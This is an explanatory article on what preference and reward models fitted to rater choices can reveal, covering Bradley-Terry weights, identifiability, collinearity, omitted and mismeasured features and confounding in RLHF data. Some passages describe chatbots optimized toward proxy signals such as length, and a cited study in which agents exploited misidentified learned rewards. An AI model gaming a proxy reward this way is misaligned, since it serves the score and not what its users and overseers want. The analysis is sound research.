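# What fitted preference models can and cannot reveal about what human raters value

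## What does a fitted preference model say about the people who supplied the data?

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two or more options a person will choose. Analysts fit such models to records of past choices, such as which chatbot answer a user liked better, which job candidate a manager shortlisted, or which patient a doctor thought more urgent. The fitted model assigns a number, called a weight, to each measured property, or feature, of the options. Whether these weights show what the choosers care about depends on what else could have produced the same choices. Psychologists who study judgment have worked on this problem as policy capturing, and computer scientists have worked on it as inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a goal from behaviour. The problem now matters in practice because companies train chatbots using preference models.

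A rater (a person who judges or compares options) might see two answers to a question about how to keep fresh basil alive in the kitchen. Answer A explains in 180 words how to trim the stems, how much water to use, how often to change it and why the fridge blackens the leaves. Answer B recommends a glass of water in 40 words. The rater picks A. She may have wanted the extra information, taken length as a sign of effort, or skimmed both and chosen the one that looked more thorough. The dataset stores only the question, the two answers and a mark beside A, which doesn't show her reason because A is both longer and more informative.

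### From choices to a chatbot

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI companies collect preference data by hiring professional raters, usually through a data vendor, and giving them detailed written instructions with priorities and corner cases. The companies also show ordinary users pairs of answers and ask which is better. Some interfaces offer a five-point or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers have often reduced the reply to A or B before training. Raters only have to prefer the chosen answer to the other one, so it may still be poor or even incorrect. Lambert also leaves open whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values. A weight fitted to their choices may therefore reflect the instructions rather than the raters' own values.

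The developer then trains a reward model, which is a preference model that scores AI outputs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into one number, $r$. For each recorded pair, the training procedure computes a penalty:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. The procedure adjusts the reward model until the average penalty is small. The penalty does not depend on why a rater chose an answer. A reward model that scores the basil answers by counting words incurs the same penalty as one that counts useful facts, provided both give the same scores.

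In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole sequence of steps is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Training pushes the chatbot toward whatever raises the score, so if extra words raise it, the answers get longer. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that developers can over-optimize it. AI models now also supply some of the comparisons, though the makers of the latest chatbots have not disclosed what proportion. Weights fitted to those comparisons describe an AI system's choices rather than a person's.

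### How a weight becomes a win rate

The penalty comes from the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of paired comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who in 1929 gave each competitor a "playing strength", and to Bradley and Terry, who formalized it in 1952. Each option has a score $s$, and the chance that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the gap between the scores:

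$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

The odds of A are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that it loses. The logarithm of these odds, called the log-odds, equals $s_A - s_B$.

To get weights, the analyst assumes that an option's score is a weighted sum of its features. Write $x_{A1}$ for the amount of feature 1 in option A (its length, say), and $w_1$ for the weight on that feature. Then

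$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = w_1(x_{A1}-x_{B1}) + w_2(x_{A2}-x_{B2}) + \dots$$

In words, the log-odds of a choice equal the weights times the feature differences.

Each added unit of a feature multiplies an answer's odds of winning by a fixed factor, but the change in win rate depends on how close the contest already was. Suppose that length has a weight of 0.2 per hundred words, and that answers A and B match on every other feature in the model. If they are equally long, each wins half the time. If A is 200 words longer, its log-odds rise to 0.4. Its odds become $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49 to 1, so it wins 60% of the time, a gain of ten percentage points. If A already leads by 2 in log-odds because of its other features, the same 200 words raise its win rate only from 88% to 92%.

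Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fit a model of this form to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The model gives each chatbot a score and adds weights for features of the answers, such as bold text, lists, length and variety of vocabulary. They measure each feature difference in standard deviations and report each weight as a percentage change in the odds. Readers can easily overestimate these effects, since a feature that adds 10% to the odds raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to a little over 52%. The size of a standardized weight also depends on how much the answers in the dataset vary, so the same raters would yield a different weight on a different set of answers.

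### Predicting a choice, changing it, and caring about it

Suppose a rater comparing answers to tax questions wants correct answers but has only two minutes per pair and cannot check the rules. She chooses by length, assuming that a longer answer took more care. The chatbots that write longer answers also use more bold type, which she does not notice. An analyst who counts bold phrases but not words will fit a sizable positive weight on bold.

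The fitted weight on bold type is a sound *predictive weight*, since the answer with more bold type will tend to win on new pairs from the same chatbots. But bold type has no *causal effect* on the rater's choices. If someone removed it and left everything else alone, she would choose exactly as before. Length does have a causal effect, because padding an answer with a paragraph of filler makes her more likely to pick it. But she does not *value* length, and she would want to change her choice if she were shown that the paragraph is filler. She values accuracy, yet a false figure slipped into an answer would change none of her choices, since she has no way to spot it.

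The analyst could partly fix this by adding word count to the model. The weight on bold text would then shrink toward zero even though the rater hadn't changed, because a predictive weight depends on the set of options and the list of features as well as on the rater.

A causal effect is the difference between the choice a rater made and the choice she would have made if an answer had differed in a single respect. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) bases its account of reward modelling on this comparison, but a dataset records only the choice she made. The paper sets out conditions under which the observed choice rates nonetheless equal those an intervention would produce. The two most important are that every relevant combination of features occurs in the data (overlap, or positivity) and that nothing unrecorded influences both which answers a rater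 sees and which she prefers. Chatbot users can easily violate the second condition by writing their own questions. In one example from the paper, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers dense with jargon, and also like such answers more than other people do. A weight on jargon fitted to the experts' votes would poorly predict how jargon affects other people's choices.

"Value" is harder to define, partly because the word has other meanings. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning a "value" is a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of AI alignment it is a moral or ethical principle. As a target for preference models, it means what the rater cares about on reflection, which can range from a principle such as honesty to a preference for short answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, uses a similar concept, the "deliberative reward",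 which is the evaluation a rater would give after taking in all the relevant information. Xing defines it by the criterion that whoever commissioned the ratings intended, so for paid raters it can differ from what they themselves care about.

Xing uses the idea to distinguish comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. If the tax rater is given two answers of equal length, one of them wrong, she will split her votes about evenly. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes assigns the two answers nearly equal scores, as it would if she had checked both and found them equally good.

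### What unlimited data would settle

More data will close some of these gaps but not others, depending on whether the model's weights are identifiable. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, starts from what one could learn from an unlimited amount of the kind of data in hand. For comparisons, that is the exact probability of each choice for every sort of pair in the data. A weight is *identifiable* if, given the model's assumptions, only one value agrees with those probabilities. If two values agree with them equally well, no estimation method can be relied on to find the right one, however many comparisons the analyst collects. Lewbel therefore addresses identification before estimation.

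Adding 5 to every option's score in a Bradley-Terry model leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same too. Fang and colleagues note that the model is therefore identifiable only up to an additive constant, which analysts fix by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that in a reward model, one can add a different constant for each question without changing the predictions. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether both answers to a question were good or both were terrible.

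Preference data can also fail to determine a feature's weight. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much raters care about politeness, but the two answers in each of 10,000 pairs are equally polite. The difference in politeness is always zero, so its weight drops out of the formula, and any value fits the data equally well. Ten million more pairs of the same kind would not narrow the range of possible values.

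Suppose instead that in twelve of the pairs the two answers differ only in politeness, and that the politer answer wins eight times. The best estimate of the weight is 0.69, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 1.9, so the analyst cannot tell whether politeness helps. But this weight is identifiable, so the analyst can estimate it more precisely by collecting more such pairs. With 1,200 of them and the same win rate, the interval narrows to between about 0.57 and 0.81.

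In practice, the boundary between the two conditions is not sharp. *What can be estimated? (2019)* treats identifiability as the requirement that an answer be unique, and adds that a usable answer must also exist and be stable, so that a small change in the data does not change it drastically. When two features almost always vary together, their separate weights are identifiable in principle but unstable in practice. There is also *partial identification*, where the data narrow the possible answers to a set but not to a single one. If longer answers in some dataset were always more informative too, and won more often than not, an analyst could conclude that length and information together attract votes but could not tell how much each contributes.

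All of this depends on the target and the assumptions. In the tax example, the votes identify the weight on bold type as a predictive weight, but they don't identify the causal effect of bold type because the analyst never recorded length. An experimenter could estimate that effect by randomly choosing which answers keep their bold type and comparing the win rates. Even a perfect experiment on every feature, though, would only show what influences this rater's choices when she has two minutes. Inferring what she cares about requires a further assumption about how her choices relate to her values.

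### What hangs on the difference

People who audit preference datasets want to know what the labels reward before anyone trains on them. *Feedback Forensics (2025)* is a toolkit that measures how strongly human feedback datasets favour traits such as politeness or concision. A trait's predictive weight is often enough to warn an auditor about what a reward model might pick up, but it is not enough to show that raters wanted the trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training (2026)* describes a pipeline that ranks concepts by how strongly the labels select for or against them within clusters of similar answers, and keeps only those whose effect has the same sign in two separate halves of the data. This is a sensible guard against having too little data, but it does not rule out a concept that merely accompanies the real cause, because the concept will accompany it in both halves.

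The problem has greater consequences when developers try to correct a reward model. A developer who decides that length is a bias can subtract its contribution from the score. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that a longer answer may also be more complete, so controlling for length can remove a real signal of quality. The fitted weight on length could be identical for the basil and tax questions, yet the subtraction might penalize a basil answer for its useful facts, while on the tax questions it would remove a habit that the rater herself would disown.

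Claims about human values depend on the strongest assumptions about the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF assumes each rater has a preference between the answers she sees and that the task captures it. They accept that this is often reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but doubt it for contested or unfamiliar questions, where people may form a view on the spot or give an answer without holding one. Even raters with stable preferences may interpret the task differently, since "helpful" can mean informative to one, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. With personalized assistants, a similar problem arises for a single user. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, distinguishes the priorities people state from the concrete features their ratings reward. A company that tunes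 an assistant to a person's ratings may build a different product from one that tunes it to that person's stated priorities.

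## Why do correlated features leave the weights in doubt?

An analyst cannot estimate a weight on politeness from pairs in which both answers are equally polite. Even when a feature does vary, its weight stays out of reach if another feature always varies with it. Suppose that in some dataset every extra hundred words of an answer bring exactly one extra fact. If $d$ is the difference between two answers in hundreds of words, it is also the difference in facts, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

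$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = w_{\text{length}}\,d + w_{\text{facts}}\,d = (w_{\text{length}}+w_{\text{facts}})\,d$$

The choices determine only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 0.5, the raters may care about length and ignore facts (0.5 for length and 0 for facts), or the reverse. They may also value facts highly and dislike length (−1.5 for length and 2 for facts). All these weights predict the same choices on every pair in the dataset, so the separate weights are not identifiable, and more pairs of the same kind would not help. The weights give different predictions for an answer that has three facts in a hundred words, but the dataset contains no such answer.

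Suppose a table has one row per pair of answers and one column per feature, and each cell holds the difference between the two answers on that feature. The separate weights are identifiable only if no column is a weighted sum of the others, a requirement called a *rank condition*. This condition can fail even when no two features correlate perfectly. If an analyst records total words, words in lists and words outside lists, the first column is the sum of the other two. She can raise the weight on total words by any amount and lower the other two weights by the same amount without changing any prediction. Because the columns hold differences within pairs, two features that seem only loosely related across the whole dataset can still be inseparable if their differences within each pair are always proportional.

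Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show what a large sample guarantees when the true scores really are weighted sums of known features. Write $d_i$ for the list of feature differences in pair $i$, $w$ for the true weights and $\hat w$ for the fitted ones. Their guarantee covers this measure of error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat w - w)\cdot d_i\big)^2}$$

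This is the typical error in the predicted log-odds for the pairs in the dataset. With high probability it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. But it can be zero while the weights are badly wrong, as with the −1.5 and 2 above. Zhu and colleagues also prove that such errors in the weights can harm a system trained on the fitted scores. They construct cases in which a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer falls short of the best possible system by at least 0.1 in true reward, on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. To address this, they lower the scores of answers of a kind that the dataset barely covers.

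### When features nearly always move together

Perfect correlation is rare. More often, two features differ in the same direction most of the time. Statisticians call the correlation *collinearity* when it is strong enough to make the separate weights hard or impossible to estimate. Unless the correlation is perfect, the weights are identifiable, but their estimates can be imprecise.

To see how much precision is lost, suppose the differences in length and informativeness, $d_1$ and $d_2$, each have variance 1 and correlate at $\rho$. The best linear guess of $d_1$ from $d_2$ is $\rho d_2$. Only the remainder, $d_1 - \rho d_2$, can show what length contributes by itself, because the model could credit everything else to informativeness. The variance of the remainder is

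$$1 - 2\rho\cdot\rho + \rho^2 = 1-\rho^2$$

In linear regression, the variance of an estimated weight is inversely proportional to the variance of this remainder. Correlation therefore multiplies the weight's variance by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, the *variance inflation factor*. At $\rho = 0.9$ the factor is $1/0.19$, or 5.3, so the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 2.3 times as large. At $\rho = 0.99$ the factor is 50.

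Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen (1998), in *A Simple Method of Sample Size Calculation for Linear and Logistic Regression*, use the same factor as an approximation for logistic regression, which includes the Bradley-Terry model. Multiplying the sample size by this factor restores the lost precision, so an analyst who needs 1,000 comparisons when the features are uncorrelated needs about 5,300 at a correlation of 0.9. Mild correlation adds little to the required sample. In their example, a study of post-traumatic stress in veterans, a heart-rate measure shared a tenth of its variance with three other bodily measures, which raised the requirement only from 905 to 1,005. With more than two features, $\rho^2$ becomes the share of a feature's variance that all the others jointly predict, which can be high even if no single correlation is.

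When two features have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between their weights is 3.2 times what it would be without correlation, while the standard error of the sum is 27% smaller. An analyst may therefore be quite sure that length and informativeness together attract votes even though the interval for each weight includes zero. Concluding from those two intervals that neither feature matters would be a mistake.

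The informative pairs are mostly those on which the features disagree, such as a short answer full of facts against a long one with few. If raters like both features and choose without noise, an answer that is both longer and more informative wins whatever the relative weights. For normally distributed differences, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the share of pairs on which two features disagree as

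$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Comparisons in which each option leads on one of the two features make up 50% of the total when the features are uncorrelated, 28% at a correlation of 0.63 and 14% at 0.9. At 0.99 they make up under 5%, so a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would contain about 450 of them. Because real choices are noisy, comparisons in which one option leads on both features also carry some information. Raters may choose an option with a large lead on one feature more reliably than an option with a large lead on the other.

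*HelpSteer2* (2024) is an open dataset for training reward models in which people scored chatbot answers on several attributes. Its scores for correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.943. If the differences in these scores between paired answers correlated as strongly, a linear model with both as features would have a variance inflation factor of 9, and the standard errors of their weights would be three times as large as with uncorrelated features.

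### Different weights, nearly the same predictions

Correlated features leave the weights in doubt even when the sample is so large that the weights have negligible standard errors and would barely vary from sample to sample. Suppose ratings depend on length and informativeness, two standardized features that correlate at 0.9, and the best-fitting weights, 0.5 for each, explain 50% of the variance in the ratings. Weights of 1 for length and 0 for informativeness would explain 47%, and so would the reverse. The first set describes a rater who cares only about length and the second a rater who cares only about informativeness, yet these raters would pick the same winner in 86% of pairs if the feature differences between the two responses are normally distributed.

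Waller (2008), in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, calls such interchangeable sets of weights *fungible*. He shows that with three or more features, every set of weights other than the best-fitting one belongs to an infinite family of sets with exactly the same fit. An analyst can choose a fit slightly below the best, compute the family of weights with that fit, and see how much the weights vary. Jones (2013), in *Fungible weights in logistic regression*, extends the method to models of choices between two options. In simulations of 64 populations, Jones found that the strength of the overall relationship determined the size of the range of fungible weights, while the correlations among the features helped determine its shape. Equal weights can predict well, as judgment researchers discovered, partly because many sets of weights predict almost equally well.

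With unlimited data an analyst would know that weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit best, so fungible weights are not a failure of identifiability. But 0.5 and 0.5 fit best only by a small margin, and only if the model is right. If the model omits a feature or uses a straight line for a curved relationship, the resulting error can easily exceed three percentage points of fit, and the best-fitting weights may then be far from the ones that describe the rater.

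Many analysts handle collinearity by adding a penalty for large weights. *Ridge* regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and the *lasso* penalizes the sum of their absolute values. In the dataset where each additional hundred words comes with one more fact, ridge splits the sum of 0.5 evenly between length and facts, provided both are in the same units, because $0.25^2+0.25^2$ is smaller than $0.5^2+0^2$. The lasso penalty is the same for every split into two positive weights. When features are nearly identical, the lasso often keeps the one that fits slightly better in the sample and sets the other's weight to zero, and a new sample can reverse the result.

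Both penalties can improve predictions, because they stop the weights from swinging to extremes such as −1.5 and 2. But they also return one set of weights when the choices alone allow many, which makes that set look better supported than it is. Suppose the true weights are 1 and 0 and the features correlate at 0.9. A ridge penalty that would shrink a lone feature's weight only from 1 to 0.91 would change these two weights to about 0.73 and 0.23, even with unlimited data, and the second feature's weight would come entirely from the penalty. An even split in a ridge model is therefore weak evidence that raters care about both features, and a zero in a lasso model is weak evidence that they ignore one.

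### When the analyst leaves a feature out

Suppose a rater scores answers by how informative they are and by nothing else, so that her rating equals informativeness exactly. Informativeness and length both have variance 1, and they correlate at 0.8 because informative answers tend to run long. The true weights are 1 on informativeness and 0 on length. An analyst who records only length and regresses the ratings on it gets a weight of 0.8 on length. In general,

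$$\text{fitted weight} = \text{true weight} + (\text{weight of the omitted feature})\times(\text{slope of the omitted feature on the recorded one})$$

which here is $0 + 1 \times 0.8$. With a hundred ratings the estimate will be somewhere near 0.8, and with ten million it will be 0.8 to three decimal places. The standard error says nothing about the mistake, since it measures only how closely the estimate clusters around 0.8.

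The correct weight for predicting this rater's ratings from length is 0.8, but the causal effect of length is zero. Records of length and ratings alone cannot establish that the effect is zero, because a rater who did respond to length with a weight of 0.8, plus some noise, could produce the same records. Omission therefore makes the causal effect unidentifiable, though the predictive weight can still be identified.

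A simple correlation between a feature and a rating depends on the answers being rated as well as on the raters. *HelpSteer2* reports a correlation of 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness, down from 0.26 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset, and takes this as a sign that verbosity influenced annotators less. But the answers changed too. Verbosity scores became less spread out, which tends to lower a correlation, and the link between verbosity and correctness may have weakened as well. Coherence also became less correlated with helpfulness, and the paper's explanation is that stronger chatbots wrote the newer answers, most of which were coherent.

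In linear regression, omitting a feature doesn't bias the other weights if it is uncorrelated with the other features. In a model of choices, it can still shrink them. Suppose two uncorrelated features each take the value +1 or −1 in every pair, equally often, and each has a weight of 2. When the first feature favours A, the second either agrees, giving A a 98% chance of winning, or disagrees, giving it 50%. An analyst who has not recorded the second feature sees the average, 74%, and fits a weight of 1.05 to the first feature instead of 2. The omitted feature acts as noise, and a Bradley-Terry model expresses every weight relative to the noise. Two groups of raters can therefore care equally about accuracy and still get different weights on it, because the analyst has recorded more of what drives one group's choices.

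*OSCAR* (2026) gives a theorem about how far an omitted influence can move the results of a comparison model. The theorem covers models that estimate both the options' scores and each judge's sensitivity, which is how strongly score gaps affect that judge's choices. If such a model ignores a tendency to favour whichever option comes first, the estimates shift only in proportion to the square of the tendency's strength when the presentation is balanced, but can shift in proportion to the strength itself when it is unbalanced. The example above shows the same squared relationship. When the omitted feature's weight is 0.4 instead of 2, the omission lowers the fitted weight on the first feature by only 0.06, and when it is 0.2, by 0.015. A small omitted influence therefore distorts the estimates little, provided the data collection has kept it uncorrelated with everything else.

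### When the analyst measures a feature badly

The obvious repair for omission is to measure the missing feature and add it to the model. Suppose the analyst of the length example now has each answer scored for informativeness, but the scores have a reliability of 0.6, which means that 60% of their variance reflects real differences in informativeness and 40% is random error. The rater hasn't changed, and her ratings still equal true informativeness. For a correlation $\rho$ between length and informativeness and a reliability $\lambda$, the regression weights are

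$$w_{\text{informativeness}} = \frac{\lambda(1-\rho^2)}{1-\lambda\rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{length}} = \frac{\rho(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda\rho^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, measured informativeness gets a weight of 0.35 and length gets 0.52. Length has the larger weight even though nobody values it, because the noisy scores capture only part of what makes an answer informative and length helps predict the rest.

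| Reliability of the informativeness scores | Weight on measured informativeness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Left out of the model | none | 0.80 |

Leaving a feature out is equivalent to measuring it with a reliability of zero, and adding a mediocre measure of it moves the weights only part of the way back toward their true values. Checking predictive accuracy won't reveal the problem, because the fitted weights explain 77% of the variance in the ratings, while the true weights of 1 and 0, applied to the noisy scores, would explain only 33%. If a developer mistook the 0.52 weight on length for a length bias and removed length from the score, the score's correlation with true informativeness would drop from 0.88 to 0.77.

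Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the same error with ice cream. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days, so the two should be unrelated once an analyst controls for temperature. In a simulated summer of 120 days, they correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature lowered the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, lowered it only to 0.33, which was still statistically significant. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the analyst would have wrongly concluded 92% of the time that ice cream sales help predict deaths even after accounting for heat.

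Larger samples increase the risk of this false conclusion. A conventional significance test should find a nonexistent effect 5% of the time. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate the actual rate when one of two features is related to the outcome only through the other, and both are measured with the same reliability. With 3,000 cases, correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.4, the rate is 48%. With 30,000 cases it is 76%, even though the correlations are only 0.2. A reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider respectable, reduces that to 25%. The noisy measure misses part of the confounding feature, and the effect of that part shows up in the other feature's weight. A larger sample makes the test more likely to detect that effect. Preference datasets are often even larger than these examples. Zilinskas and colleagues, for instance, analysed 137,000 French votes.

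The same thing happens in comparisons. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes a simulation in which choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with exact features, but the analyst fits the model using perturbed features. More comparisons reduce the statistical error, but the error from the perturbed features remains.

Unlike length, which is easy to count, properties such as accuracy, politeness or informativeness usually have to be judged, and analysts increasingly use a language model to judge them. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) treats such a machine-made score as the true feature plus an error whose size can vary from case to case. An analyst who can estimate the reliability of the scores can correct for this error. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of answer quality in research interviews, does this with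 simulation extrapolation. The analyst adds extra noise to the machine-made scores, sees how the weights change as the noise grows, and extrapolates back to what they would be with no noise. After the correction, some characteristics of the answers lost statistical significance, but relevance to the research question remained by far the strongest predictor, which makes that finding more credible.

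Such a correction assumes that the errors are random, but a language model might consistently overrate the informativeness of longer answers. Suppose the ratings equal true informativeness, and the model's score equals true informativeness plus half the length, with no random error. The ratings then equal the score minus half the length, so the regression gives weights of 1 and −0.5, as though the rater disliked long answers. Repeated scores from the same model would agree perfectly, so the estimated reliability would be 1. Without outside evidence about the scoring errors, the true weights are not identifiable, because several combinations of rater weights and scoring errors fit the same data.

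### When raters choose the questions

Medical experts can considerably distort the weight on jargon if they like jargon and also ask questions that draw it. Suppose a group of experts and a group of laypeople each make 1,000 comparisons on a site where users type their own questions. In 900 of the experts' pairs, but only 100 of the laypeople's, one answer uses technical jargon and the other does not. Experts prefer the jargon 80% of the time and laypeople 30%. Jargon therefore wins 750 of these 1,000 pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model gives it a weight of 1.10. If both groups had seen such pairs equally often, jargon would have won 55% of the time, for a weight of 0.20. Expertise is a *confounder* here because it influences both which answers a rater sees and which she prefers.

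*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) shows that different groups of people choose different topics. Participants from many countries talked with 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing and rated the answers. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and people in the United States asked about abortion more often than those in any other region. Of the estimated links between identity and topic, 11% were significant at the 99% level, far more than chance would produce, though most links were too weak to detect. The paper warns that topic therefore confounds differences in which models people prefer, because a group may ask more about a subject that one model handles badly. Comparing only conversations on similar subjects reduces this problem. Participants of different backgrounds still had different preferences when they wrote practically identical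 prompts, so topic does not explain all the disagreement. To limit the effect of answer length, another confounder, the designers instructed every model to keep its answers within 50 words.

Whether more data would help depends on what the analyst has recorded. If she knows who the experts are, she can estimate a weight for each group and average the two in any proportion she likes. The 100 laypeople's pairs are few, but more would make the estimate precise. If she has not recorded expertise or a proxy for it, more votes will not change the weight of 1.10.

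### What the data must contain

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume *overlap*, *unconfoundedness* and *consistency* to infer causal effects from observed choices. Overlap means that every relevant combination can occur in the data. Unconfoundedness means that there are no unrecorded confounders. Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one the rater would make if shown that question and those two answers. It fails if, for example, the interface sometimes records a click on one answer as a choice of the other.

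Overlap can't realistically hold for whole texts, because almost every answer is unique. The paper therefore assumes *latent sufficiency*, which means that a limited set of features captures everything about the question and answers that affects the rater's preferences. Overlap then only has to hold for combinations of features, and an analyst can predict the choice between two new answers from past choices between answers with the same features. But leaving out a feature that matters violates sufficiency, so omitted features are again a problem.

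Overlap is a stronger requirement than the rank condition. Suppose complete answers in a dataset are always long, while incomplete ones may be long or short. Because length varies among the incomplete answers, the rank condition holds, and a Bradley-Terry model can give completeness and length separate weights. The model will then predict how a short, complete answer would fare, though no rater has seen one. That prediction relies on the assumption that the effects of the two features add up. The paper gives a reason to doubt such assumptions. The ideal conciseness may be higher for a summary than for creative writing, in which case a single weight on conciseness would fit neither. With overlap, the analyst could check whether the effects add up instead of assuming it.

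If overlap and the other conditions hold, the data identify the average effect of a single feature. For a feature that is either present or absent, the paper adapts a measure called the *average marginal component effect*, which is the rate at which an answer with the feature beats an answer without it when the two match in every other respect, averaged over a mix of those other respects that the analyst chooses. Bullet points might help in a set of instructions and hurt in a condolence letter, so their average effect, even when identified, depends on the share of condolence letters in the mix. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the paper notes that data gathered in several settings may allow weaker ones.

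### An experiment with correlated features

To test the effect of limited overlap, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model had scored chatbot answers for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. They computed the winner of each pair by a rule that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾, rather than asking anyone for preferences, so they knew the right answer. They trained a reward model on each of four sets of 15,000 comparisons, in which the differences in the two qualities correlated at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The reward models received a language model's numerical representation of each text, but not the scores for the two qualities.

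The researchers tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs in which one answer was better on one quality and worse on the other.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on pairs where the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

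As the training correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the reward models lose nearly half of their advantage over chance (50% accuracy) on the conflicting pairs, but less than a tenth of it on the familiar ones. A developer who tested only on held-out data from the same source would barely notice the loss. The two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 across UltraFeedback, so training on an ordinary sample of it would already substantially reduce accuracy on conflicting pairs. These pairs are somewhat harder even when the qualities are uncorrelated in training, presumably because the two qualities partly cancel and leave a smaller gap between the answers.

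The paper classifies this as a statistical failure. Training included all the necessary combinations, though some were rare, and unlimited data would in principle have let the reward model find the right rule. By the formula for normal differences, the two features favor different responses in about 7,500 of 15,000 pairs at a correlation of 0, and in about 2,150 at 0.9. Because a fixed rule chose the winners, the experiment shows how well a reward model recovers known weights, but not how human raters weigh truthfulness.

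Experiments on other tasks have also found that reward models can predict preferences accurately without learning the true reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons predicted new preferences about as well as those they had trained on. Yet agents trained to maximize the learned rewards scored very badly on the true reward, and the learned rewards ranked these agents above agents trained on the true reward. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that learned rewards often depend on features that merely accompany the preferred behaviour, and fail when the correlation disappears or reverses. Adding the raters' stated reasons made their reward models up to 1.5 times as accurate on such data.

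### An experiment with confounded raters

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied confounding with HH-RLHF, a dataset with two parts. One part contains mostly requests for assistance, with labels for which answer is more helpful. The other contains attempts to elicit harmful replies, with labels for which answer is more harmless, so the type of question perfectly predicts the rater's objective in the original data. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for which answer would be preferred under the opposite objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these to build training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the objective matched the type of question in 50% to 100% of cases. At 50%, the two are unrelated.

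They compared three reward models, each with the rater's objective as an input. The basic model added the objective to its other inputs. The "multihead" model computed one shared set of features from the text and scored them separately for each objective. The "adversarial" model also trained a second network to predict the objective from the shared features, and adjusted the features to make those predictions fail, so that they would carry less information about the type of question.

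The hard test was a mismatched case, such as predicting which reply to a harmful request a rater would choose if she cared only about helpfulness. When question type and objective were unrelated in training, the basic model got 60.0% of these cases right and the adversarial model 63.7%. Accuracy fell to 55.9% and 58.9% when question type and objective matched in 90% of training cases, and to 54.9% and 53.5% when they always matched, so the adversarial design no longer helped. But accuracy on matched cases rose with the confounding, from 60.9% to 64.1% for the basic model and from 66.3% to 68.4% for the adversarial one.

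At 90%, the training set still contains about 3,000 mismatched comparisons, so the difficulty is statistical, and a better design or more data can reduce it. At 100% there are none, and the overlap condition fails. A rule that helpfulness-minded raters apply only to ordinary requests then fits the training data as well as one they apply to all requests, so an analyst cannot identify which replies to harmful requests they would choose without further assumptions. The experiment's data were also easier to analyze than most real datasets, because the rater's objective was recorded for every comparison. Without that record, an analyst may be unable to separate the effect of an answer's features from the aims of the people who happened to see them, even if all the combinations occur in the dataset.

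## What did judgment researchers learn from fitting weights to individual judges?

Psychologists who study judgment avoid much of this confounding by choosing the cases themselves and fitting a separate model to each rater. Every rater sees the same cases, so a rater's interests cannot affect which cases she sees, and the cases contain only features that the researcher has recorded. These psychologists call the method *policy capturing*, the rater a "judge" and the features "cues".

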